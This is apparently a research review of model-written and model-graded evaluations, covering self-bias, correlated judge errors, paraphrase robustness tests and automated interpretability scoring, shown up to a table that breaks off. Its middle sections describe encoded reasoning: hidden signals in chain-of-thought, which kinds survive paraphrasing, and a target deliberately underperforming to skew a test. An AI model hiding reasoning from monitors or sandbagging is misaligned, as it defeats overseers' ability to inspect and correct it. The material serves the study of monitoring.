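If a model scores 66% on its own test and the reference models average 60%, its relative score is 1.10. If it scores 50% on the human-made test and they also average 50%, its relative score is 1.00, and its self-bias is 0.10. Across seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues found signs that some models had seen questions from the human-made tests in training, which inflates their scores on those tests and makes their self-bias look smaller.

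Wrong answer keys were the main cause. In mathematics, a model's relative score rose by 0.092 when it supplied the key for human-written questions, by 0.025 through its choice of questions, and by 0.021 through its phrasing of them. In language understanding, the three increases were 0.055, 0.008 and 0.006. When the model takes the test, it repeats the mistakes it made in the key, and they are marked correct. Style matters less here than Xu and colleagues suggest it does for translation, but their tests had no answer key, and the models were writing in languages they knew less well.

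The remedy in *SILENCER* uses several generators. They share their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and see one another's answers before settling on a key. An algorithm then pools the questions, taking more from generators whose results agree with those of the pool as a whole. The table gives self-bias before and after, and the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-made tests:

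| Task | Self-bias before | Self-bias after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.121 | 0.014 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Language understanding | 0.080 | 0.001 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 0.110 | 0.005 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Most of the improvement came from pooling. In mathematics, the changes to topics, wording and answer keys together lowered self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the questions in equal shares lowered it to 0.022, and the weighting lowered it further to 0.014. In a pool, each model's own questions are a fraction of the test, so its advantage on them counts for less. With equal shares, self-bias was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven.

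Pooling does not remove a mistake that all the generators make. After the generators were given one another's answers, the share of correct answer keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. This estimate also relies on another model, o3-mini, as the judge.

### Why a second model is not an independent checker

Suppose a generator gives the wrong key for 10% of its four-option questions, and a second model, also wrong 10% of the time, answers the questions as a check. If their mistakes were independent, both would choose the same wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.3%, of the questions, and comparing their answers would expose nearly every wrong key. But suppose the second model fails on half the questions that the generator gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those failures. The two models would then agree on a wrong key for 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3%, of the questions, nine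 times as many.

It is realistic for two models that both get a question wrong to choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that rate among 71 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guesses. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

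Shared errors also distort grading. A judge that relies on its own answers accepts a tested model's wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer when its own answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured whether judges favour targets that make similar mistakes. Two accurate models agree often just because both are right, so their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

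$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities the models give to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. For two models that are right 90% of the time on four-option questions, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813. If they agree on 90% of the questions, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.46. A $\kappa_p$ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

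Goel and colleagues had 9 models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The correlation between the score a judge gave a model and the similarity between the two averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models give better answers and are also more similar to a good judge. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a small Qwen model 71% and a large Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

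Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, better models will be better checkers individually, but a second model's opinion will add less.

Models could make the same mistakes simply because questions are hard or wrong answers are tempting. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for both by estimating how often each pair of 18 models should fail together given each question's difficulty, and pick the same wrong answer given its popularity with other models. Many pairs exceeded these rates, including GPT-5 and recent Claude and Gemini models. When a judge's failures overlapped more with a target's, a smaller share of the answers it accepted from that target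 tended to be correct, with rank correlations of about 0.5. That share is also lower for weak targets, whatever the judge, so this is less direct evidence of favouritism than Goel and colleagues' result, which controlled for accuracy.

Voting among models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Kuai and colleagues raised the accuracy of a three-judge panel from 84.7% to 88.1% by giving more accurate judges more weight. When they also gave less weight to judges that shared errors with the target or one another, accuracy rose only to 88.2%.

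Models can favor their own outputs even when the grading criteria are clear. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the code to find out. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, but it was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes the code may misunderstand it in the same way when it checks the code. On a separate set of instruction-following tasks, a panel of judges from five model families reduced this bias but did not remove it. Running the code avoids the bias. Where no such check exists, Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's errors on each target separately, against answers known to be correct.

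## Rewriting questions and reasoning to see whether the answer survives

A generator can also reword existing questions instead of writing new ones, but the rewording may change which answers are correct. If the target answers the original correctly and is marked wrong on the reworded version, evaluators usually conclude that it is *brittle*, meaning that its answers depend on how a question is phrased. Suppose "Which gas do plants take in during photosynthesis?" becomes "Which gas do plants exchange during photosynthesis?", and the options include both carbon dioxide and oxygen. A target that picks oxygen is marked wrong, although oxygen is also a correct answer to the reworded question.

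Evaluators also have a model reword a target's written reasoning to check it for hidden information. If the target's answer stays the same, that is evidence that the reasoning contains none. The model that does the rewording, called a *paraphraser*, can distort the results whether it rewords questions or reasoning. It may alter the meaning, which can change the target's answers and cause a false alarm, or it may change too little to expose brittleness or hidden information.

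### Reworded science questions

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested two small open models on 599 questions from ARC, a collection of grade-school science questions divided into an easy set and a hard set. Each model answered the original questions and then versions that the other model had reworded.

| Target | Paraphraser | Part of ARC | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reworded | Drop |
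|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Easy | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Hard | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Easy | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Hard | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

(One drop differs from the subtraction because of rounding.) Navarro Carranza suggests that the models rely partly on familiar phrasing, perhaps because they saw the questions in training.

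The controls rule out some other explanations. The targets always gave their most likely answer, so the drops do not come from random sampling. The answer options kept the same wording, and neither model answered questions written in its own style.

A program checked that each rewording was not empty, differed from the original question and was at least 60% as long. No automatic check compared their meanings, so a rewording that lost the word "not" would pass. If a rewording failed, the paraphraser tried again, and after repeated failures the original question stayed in the test. Navarro Carranza read some of the rewordings and found that a few had gained or lost information, but the paper gives no count.

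The formula for invalid items in the first section shows how many bad rewordings could explain the whole drop. Qwen got 10% of the original easy questions wrong and 16% of the reworded ones. Suppose it is not brittle at all, so that it still gets 10% of the valid rewordings wrong, and that on an invalid one it can only guess among four options and is wrong 75% of the time. Then the share of invalid rewordings is

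$$e = \frac{0.16 - 0.10}{0.75 - 0.10} \approx 0.09$$

If Qwen still got half the invalid questions right, the share would have to be 15%. For Mistral's 10-point drop, the two figures are 17% and 29%.

Mistral's larger drop on the easy questions could mean that Mistral is more brittle or that Qwen is a worse paraphraser, because Mistral answered only questions that Qwen had reworded. Navarro Carranza acknowledges that the results reflect both models. A crossed design, in which several other paraphrasers reword the questions for both tested models, could separate the two effects.

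### Rewordings that people checked or wrote

Real paraphrasers produce invalid rewordings at about the rate that would explain Qwen's drop. For *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword the instructions for 25 tasks, such as "write a word that doesn't contain the letter l". A person read all of the roughly 5,000 rewordings and accepted 90% for one group of tasks and 84% for the other. The researchers then tested up to 16 open models on only the accepted rewordings, and the models' ranking often depended on which one was used. One model came first on a task with one wording and ninth with another.

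For another 14 tasks, the researchers used 7 to 12 human-written instructions per task. They scored how well the rankings from different instructions agreed, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every instruction gives the same ranking. Agreement ranged from 0.32 to 0.91 for human-written instructions and from 0.27 to 0.87 for model-written ones. These ranges are not directly comparable because the tasks differed, but human rewording also changed the rankings. The choice of instruction made a statistically significant difference on 7 of the 14 tasks with human-written instructions, compared with 21 of the 25 with model-written ones. Part of that gap may arise because there were far fewer human-written versions, which makes a difference harder to detect.

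Some of the clearest evidence of brittleness comes from changing one word. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in an instruction to write a word without a certain letter raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 19% to 81% but lowered the smaller Flan-T5-Large's from 54% to 12%. These opposite changes suggest that the new instruction wasn't simply worse, since a worse instruction should have lowered both models' accuracy. Both models are old and small by current standards, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about today's leading models.

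Mizrahi and colleagues also compared the models' rankings before and after removing the invalid instructions. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.95 or higher once they excluded one task with a scoring error. They conclude that evaluators may not need to check rewordings by hand. That is reasonable for ranking models, because every model gets the same bad instructions, which may lower all their scores by about the same amount. But their results don't justify skipping the check for a claim that rewording lowers a particular model's score by 6 points, because bad instructions can cause that drop without changing the ranking.

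This distinction matters for a much larger study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), which tested 34 models. GPT-4o mini wrote five reworded versions of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. The models' rankings changed little, with correlations above 0.9, but most scores fell. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, 28 models did worse on the reworded questions and only one did better. GPT-4o mini was also one of the models tested, so it answered questions it had reworded itself.

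Lunardi and colleagues checked only indirectly, through the targets' answers, whether the rewordings kept each question's meaning. As they added more versions of each question, the targets gave more distinct answers, which they took as a sign that the rewordings were varied but faithful. But adding a version can never reduce the number of distinct answers, so unfaithful rewordings would show the same pattern. Average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth version, which suggests that the two were equally hard, but both could have differed in meaning from the original.

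The instructions that Lunardi and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini may have caused some drift. The researchers told it to avoid negations, which is difficult for a question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?" They also told it to complete any sentence fragment in a natural way. In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, the target reads the start of a description and chooses the best continuation. A paraphraser that completes the description may add its own continuation, and the correct option may then no longer fit. The researchers plan to check the rewordings by hand.

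### Different kinds of rewording

Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for five kinds of rewording: new prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, formal style, and African American English. Two people judged 4,452 rewordings, and a third settled disagreements. A rewording had to preserve the meaning, sound natural and make only the requested change.

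The share of rewrites that passed depended heavily on the kind of change. For the switch of voice, people accepted only about 33% of GPT-4o's attempts and 39% of DeepSeek's. Most of the rejected attempts had not followed the instruction, for example by also swapping in synonyms, so the rejection rates overstate how often the meaning changed. For synonyms, the usual fault was unnatural wording. The two people often disagreed about that, with an agreement score of only about 0.2, where 0 is chance.

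Chataigner and colleagues then built an automatic filter from grammar checks and measures of similarity and fluency. People had accepted 93% of the formal rewordings that passed the filter, but 43% of the switches of voice that passed, only slightly better than with no filter.

They used the filtered rewordings to test nine models on MMLU and on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Averaged over the five kinds of change, accuracy moved by at most 1.2% of its original value on BBQ and 2.2% on MMLU. Six of the nine models had scored below 28% on the original MMLU questions, where guessing gives 25%, so they had little accuracy to lose.

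Some subjects showed larger effects than the averages. The strongest model, Gemma 3 12B, lost nearly 12% of its accuracy on abstract algebra when the voice changed, and gained more than 5% on econometrics with synonyms. Chataigner and colleagues see these changes as sensitivities that ordinary paraphrasing does not reveal. But the largest drop came from the kind of rewording that their filter handled worst, and they had tuned the filter on short descriptions of people from BBQ, which have little in common with algebra questions. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the model is brittle, though it is a good reason to have someone read the reworded algebra questions.

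Reading every rewording takes a lot of work, but evaluators can learn most of what they need from the questions on which the target's result changed. Suppose a target answers 300 questions. After rewording, 30 answers go from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, so the score falls by 6 points. People read these 42 rewordings and find that the meaning changed in 14 of the 30 and 2 of the 12. Excluding those leaves 16 losses and 10 gains, so valid rewordings lowered the score by only about 2 points. The readers should also get some questions on which the result stayed the same, without being told which are which. Otherwise they could guess that every rewording they read had changed the result.

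### Models that check rewordings

Evaluators who cannot afford human readers often ask a model whether two sentences mean the same thing. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B in this role by asking, in otherwise identical prompts, whether the sentences were "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content".

The choice of phrase made a large difference. One of the datasets, PAWS, contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. In PAWS, 44% of the training pairs are labelled as paraphrases. Llama accepted 79% when asked about "paraphrases", 59% when asked about semantic equivalence and 56% when asked about content. Even if the 79% included every true paraphrase, at least 35 of every 79 accepted pairs would be wrong according to the labels. Some of the labels are doubtful, but a filter for reworded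 questions needs to catch small changes in wording that alter the meaning.

Michail and colleagues also had two people label 338 pairs of very similar sentences, and 32% were paraphrases. Llama was wrong on 56%, 38% and 42% of these pairs with the three prompts, while a filter that rejected every pair would have been wrong on only 32%.

A stricter prompt wrongly rejects more true paraphrases. Asking about "semantic equivalence" instead of "paraphrases" cut the average rate of wrong acceptances from 9.3% to 1.2% on pairs that were clearly not paraphrases, but raised the rate of wrong rejections from 11.8% to 41.0% on true paraphrases. With all three prompts, Llama rejected "The disaster saddened the girl" as a paraphrase of "The girl was saddened by the disaster", but accepted a pair in which one sentence denied that sleeper cells were the threat and the other called them the only significant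 threat. A filter that rejects harmless grammatical changes could leave mostly near-copies of the original questions, and even a brittle target model would look stable on those.

Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes. It could still misread some questions in the same way as the paraphraser, since different models often make the same errors. Evaluators can measure this by testing the filter on rewordings that people have already judged, including some with a small deliberate change of meaning.

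### Why evaluators paraphrase reasoning

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers can read this text, or have another model read it, to look for mistakes and bad intentions. This works only if the text contains the reasoning the model relies on. A model could in principle use details that readers ignore, such as its choice between two synonyms, to carry information to later steps. Researchers call this *encoded reasoning*. It is a form of *steganography*, which means hiding a message in something that looks ordinary.

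In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used paraphrasing to test whether the exact phrasing of a model's reasoning carries useful information. A 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant answered multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks. The same model, given a separate prompt, reworded the beginning of its reasoning. It then continued from the reworded text and gave its answer. If the original phrasing had carried useful information, the model's accuracy should have fallen.

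The paraphraser was not given the question, so that it would not improve the reasoning by solving the problem. It also reworded only part of the chain, because the last steps almost always state the answer, and the target would have copied it.

Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly every benchmark, so Lanham and colleagues conclude that the phrasing is unlikely to be what makes reasoning helpful. The result is most informative for AQuA, a set of algebra problems, because reasoning raised accuracy there by 15 points. On the other seven benchmarks, reasoning changed accuracy by less than 5 points in either direction, so even losing all the encoded information could have had only a small effect. The target also wrote the rest of the reasoning in its own words, so it could have restored some of what the paraphraser had removed.

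### The test of Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, for Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluation included a more elaborate paraphrase test. It looked for encoding that the model might have learned during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, describe three steps:

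1. The evaluators collect reasoning that led the trained model to correct answers, and another model paraphrases it.
2. They take two copies of the base model, the version from before reinforcement learning. They train one copy on the original reasoning and the other on the paraphrased reasoning.
3. They compare the two copies on new problems. If both do about equally well, the evaluators conclude that the trained model's ability did not depend on encoded information.

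Training on the paraphrased reasoning did not reduce performance, according to thezvi's summary in *Claude Opus 4.6*. As of their April 2026 paper, Anwar and colleagues knew of no other leading developer that had published a test for encoded reasoning.

Equal scores could mean that the reasoning contained nothing hidden, or that the paraphraser left a hidden signal intact and both copies learned from it. Anwar and colleagues add that the copy trained on the original reasoning might fail to learn the encoding from a limited number of examples, in which case neither copy would benefit from it.

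A gap between the copies would also be ambiguous, because the paraphraser might have removed a hidden signal, or it might have dropped a necessary step or made the reasoning harder to learn from. Anwar and colleagues note that Roger, who proposed the test in 2025, had warned that both paraphrasing and retraining make the results hard to interpret.

### Paraphrasing text with a known signal

Anwar and colleagues used a *planted-answer test* to find out whether a paraphraser removes hidden information. In this kind of test, researchers give the target a known trait so that they know the right result in advance. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to summarise loan applications and, separately, to accept or reject an application from the summary alone. In this artificial setting, the correct decision depended entirely on the applicant's nationality, and the financial details predicted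 that decision only about 70% of the time.

The researchers trained six versions of the model, and each learned a different way to signal the nationality in its summaries. Two signals were in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the content (which points the summary made and how it presented them). All six versions then made the correct decision every time.

The researchers used the base model to paraphrase 1,000 new summaries for each signal, with two sets of instructions. The light version adapted Roger's instructions for rewording mathematical reasoning. In the heavy version, they asked the model to disrupt every possible hidden signal while keeping the meaning. They then measured how often the trained model still made the right decision. Guessing would be right roughly 50% of the time, since about half of the applications should be accepted.

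| Signal | Accuracy before | After light paraphrasing | After heavy paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, first | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, second | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Content, first | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Content, second | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Light paraphrasing fully removed only one of the six signals. An evaluator who relied on light paraphrasing could have wrongly concluded that the other summaries contained no hidden information. Heavy paraphrasing weakened all the formatting and wording signals but barely affected those in the content. A paraphraser that keeps the meaning also keeps any signal that is part of the meaning, so better instructions would not solve this.

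An accuracy of 38% means the paraphrased summaries still contained some information about the correct decision, since reversing every decision would give 62% accuracy. A model trained on the paraphrased text, as in the test of Opus 4.6, might learn to use that information.

These results show that a paraphraser can miss hidden information, but they don't show that this happened in the Opus 4.6 test. Anwar and colleagues checked only the paraphrasing and did not repeat the retraining. They also planted simple signals by direct training. They point out that signals that develop during reinforcement learning may be less regular and easier to disrupt, and that a model has fewer ways to vary the content of mathematical reasoning than of a loan summary.

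### The clean-text control

Heavy paraphrasing also damaged the summaries. For each signal, Anwar and colleagues had a model compare 100 pairs of original and paraphrased summaries to check whether the paraphrases kept the financial and employment details. It found damage in 12% to 24% of the heavily paraphrased summaries, depending on the signal, and in no more than 6% of the lightly paraphrased ones. The same base model had done the paraphrasing, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

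In a second check that did not rely on that judge, the researchers trained another copy of the model to make loan decisions from ordinary summaries with no planted signal. They then tested it on 2,000 more ordinary summaries before and after paraphrasing them.

| Summaries | All cases | Cases to accept | Cases to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Light paraphrasing | 67% | 69% | 66% |
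| Heavy paraphrasing | 66% | 74% | 59% |

Heavy paraphrasing lowered overall accuracy by only 3 points, but it lowered accuracy on cases the model should have rejected by 8 points. Accuracy on cases it should have accepted rose by 3 points, which is small enough to be chance. If the two kinds of case were equally common, the model accepted about 52% of applications before heavy paraphrasing and 57% or 58% afterwards.

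Errors in the summaries explain the shift. Some exact sums had become vague or disappeared. One summary gave annual expenses as monthly expenses, overstating them twelvefold. Another changed 12 years of employment to "a decade and a half". Anwar and colleagues found that the lost details often counted against an applicant, as high expenses would, so the model became more likely to accept.

This is why a paraphrase test needs clean text as a control. When accuracy falls on text that might contain a hidden signal, the cause could be the loss of the signal or damage to the content. Clean text has no signal to lose, so any change there comes from the paraphrasing itself. If the paraphraser damages both texts equally, then

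$$\text{loss due to a hidden signal} = \text{drop on suspect text} - \text{drop on clean text}$$

Suppose a model trained on paraphrased reasoning scores 6 points lower than one trained on the originals. If the same procedure lowers the score by 5 points on clean reasoning, a hidden signal could account for only 1 point of the drop. Without this control, an evaluator might attribute all 6 points to encoded reasoning.

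Nobody can be sure which of a trained model's reasoning is free of encoding. The test of Opus 4.6 already assumes that the base model had not learned any encoding, so evaluators could use the base model's correct reasoning as the control. The control would have to resemble the suspect reasoning in subject, length and style, because the amount of damage from paraphrasing depends on the text. Evaluators should also compare the results by type of case, since a test made up mostly of loans to accept would have made heavy paraphrasing look harmless or even helpful.

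The clean-text control can reveal a false alarm, but not whether equal scores are falsely reassuring. To check that, evaluators need to plant a signal in the text and test whether the paraphraser removes it and whether the retrained model would have learned it.

### Comparing the target with an outsider

Anwar and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on erasing the signal. It compares how much the reasoning helps the target with how much it helps a *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the encoding. The difference is the *steganographic gap*:

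$$\Delta = (T_{\text{with}} - T_{\text{without}}) - (S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}})$$

Here $T$ is the target's accuracy and $S$ is the sentinel's, each measured with and without the reasoning. If the reasoning raises the target's accuracy from 40% to 90% and the sentinel's from 40% to 60%, the gap is 50 − 20 = 30 points. The reasoning then contains something the target can use but the sentinel can't.

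For the loan summaries, the researchers subtracted the sentinel's accuracy from the target's. The difference was between 27 and 52 points for the six signals, including both content signals that had survived paraphrasing.

The comparison can also show that a signal is not hidden. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to convey an applicant's nationality through the summary's tone without stating it. The trained model made the expected loan decision about 88% of the time, but so did a base model that had never seen the code. Any capable reader could pick up the tone, so there was no positive gap.

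The result now depends on the sentinel. For one of the formatting signals, the sentinel scored only 48%, because the summaries looked unlike those it had trained on, and it accepted nearly every application. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%, which cut the gap from 52 points to about 35. Part of the original gap therefore came from the unfamiliar style of the summaries rather than hidden information. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels of different ability, because a gap that persists with the stronger ones is less likely to come from a sentinel's weakness. The target can also distort the result by deliberately doing badly so that its reasoning appears to be of little use to it.

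## Explanations of neurons and features written and scored by models

Researchers can look for evidence of how a model reaches an answer in its written reasoning and in its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A *neuron* is a unit of the network that produces one number for each token (a word or part of a word). If that number is high on the names of cities and near zero elsewhere, the neuron is probably related to cities.

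Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often break activations down into *features*, each of which should correspond to a single concept. They find features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained on the target's activations. It turns a list of activations $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $f$, then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

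The SAE learns $W$ and $b$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards the SAE for keeping $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and nearly all feature strengths at zero. One SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B turns 3,584 activations into 16,384 features.

Training does not label the features, and there are too many for people to examine one by one, so models do the work. One model, the *explainer*, describes what each feature responds to, and another, the *scorer*, tests the description. In this kind of evaluation, the explainer is the generator and the scorer is the judge. Often the same model does both jobs.

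### From activations to a score

The procedure comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the steps:

1. The researchers run the target on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and record the neuron's activation on every token.
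2. They show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with the numbers, and it writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. In a separate prompt, GPT-4 gets the description and new text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
4. The correlation between the predicted and real activations is the score. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.

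Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain almost nothing to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of random excerpts and those with the highest activations (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). Even on this mixture, the average score for neurons in layer 10 of the network's 48 layers was only 0.147. OpenAI said in its announcement that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. It reported that more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, though it noted that this was "according to GPT-4".

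### What a low score can mean

A score of 0.15 has at least four possible causes. The neuron may follow no pattern that anyone could describe, the explainer may have missed the pattern, the scorer may have misapplied a good description, or the sampled texts may have been unrepresentative.

Lee and colleagues showed that the explainer's prompt can lower the scores of its explanations. The original prompt listed every token with its activation. They replaced this with ordinary text followed by a list of the most active tokens. The new prompt raised the average score on the same neurons from 0.172 to 0.212 when GPT-3.5 was the explainer, but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

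EleutherAI, a research organisation, found that the same explanations received different scores from large and small scoring models, although the models tended to agree on which explanations were better.

Testing an explainer on patterns with known descriptions can help separate a poor explainer from an uninterpretable neuron. Bills and colleagues made 19 such tests, called "neuron puzzles", from artificial activation patterns. If an explainer fails on one, the cause isn't that the pattern has no description. Atkinson and Feucht summarise a similar test of another explanation method, which recovered 88% of the planted descriptions. With a narrower set of texts or a lot of added noise, it recovered about 67%. The texts came from the same collection as the planted descriptions, so the method would probably do worse on real features.

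Real features have no known correct explanations. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, tried to find the source of failures in the Gemma SAE by combining three explainers, three kinds of score and the judgement of three experts. Each expert spent about two hours examining features and the texts that activated them. In total, the experts attributed failures to a feature with no coherent pattern 61 times and to an explainer that had missed a pattern 20 times. This suggests that better explainers would fix only a minority of the failures, but the software chose which features the experts saw, so the ratio is not an estimate for the whole SAE. A feature judged incoherent may also follow a pattern that neither the experts nor the explainers recognise.

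Kim and colleagues also classified the features using score thresholds alone, and 58% of the features with no coherent pattern counted as well explained. One of the researchers had decided which features had no coherent pattern, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, so the figure depends partly on that person's judgement.

### How a high score can be wrong

Suppose a feature responds to whales, dolphins and sharks. The explainer misclassifies sharks as mammals and describes the feature as "marine mammals". The scorer then receives seven texts about whales or dolphins, three about sharks and ten about other things. If it also misclassifies sharks as mammals, it predicts activity on all ten sea-animal texts and is right on all 20 texts. A scorer that classifies sharks as fish is right on only 17. The shared mistake raises the score, but a person who reads "marine mammals" will wrongly conclude that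 the feature ignores sharks.

The explainer's and scorer's errors cancel out because both give the description the same mistaken meaning. This is most likely when one model both writes and scores the explanations, though different models also share many mistakes. A crossed design, in which several scorers each score explanations from several explainers, would show whether scorers give unusually high marks to explanations from their own model.

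Bills and colleagues knew that an explanation might help the scorer in ways that people could not read. They asked people to compare explanations as a check, and people preferred the ones with higher scores. This is somewhat reassuring about the average explanation, but it would not catch an error in a plausible description such as "marine mammals" unless people also checked the description against texts about sharks.

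Descriptions can also score well even when they are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the explainer describes it as "the word 'stop'", the scorer predicts activity on every "stop". The score can still be high, since most random texts do not contain the word. The test needs texts with "stop" in other contexts to expose the mistake.

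Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether GPT-2 XL's neurons responded to all and only the texts that fitted GPT-4's descriptions. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates. These errors could come from shared misunderstandings or broad descriptions, and the error rates alone do not distinguish between the two.

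### Four kinds of score

Predicting a number for every token is expensive. In 2024, EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods, but $1,300 with simpler scores and an open model. Four kinds of score are now common:

- **Simulation** is the method of Bills and colleagues. The scorer predicts activations from the description, and the score is their correlation with the real ones, from −1 to 1.
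- **Detection** asks the scorer which whole texts activate the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a random activating text above a random inactive one, so 0.5 is chance.
- **Fuzzing** marks some of the tokens in each text and asks the scorer whether the marked ones fit the description. Chance is again 0.5.
- **Purity** works in the other direction. The scorer judges which texts express the described concept, and the score measures how consistently those texts have the highest activations. The maximum is 1.

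*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) scaled this approach up to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). EleutherAI found a correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of detection and fuzzing scores, so the methods agree only partly. It also reported that scorers failed badly at recognising wrongly marked texts in the fuzzing test.

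### How much the procedure changes the score

In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far these four scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. They studied SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 features in each experiment. They changed one thing at a time:

- **Corpus:** the texts came from the Pile (a mixed collection on which the SAEs had been trained), general web pages, Wikipedia or computer code.
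- **Example draw:** they took five random samples of ten texts from the 100 that activated the feature most.
- **Explainer:** either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the description.
- **Wording:** they scored each description and three paraphrases of it.

In a fifth experiment, they compared three SAE designs. Gemini Flash was always the scorer.

They summarised consistency with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

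$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues call good, while they call values below 0.5 poor. The estimated ICC can fall slightly below zero when scores of the same feature differ as much as scores of different features.

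In each cell, the first value is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
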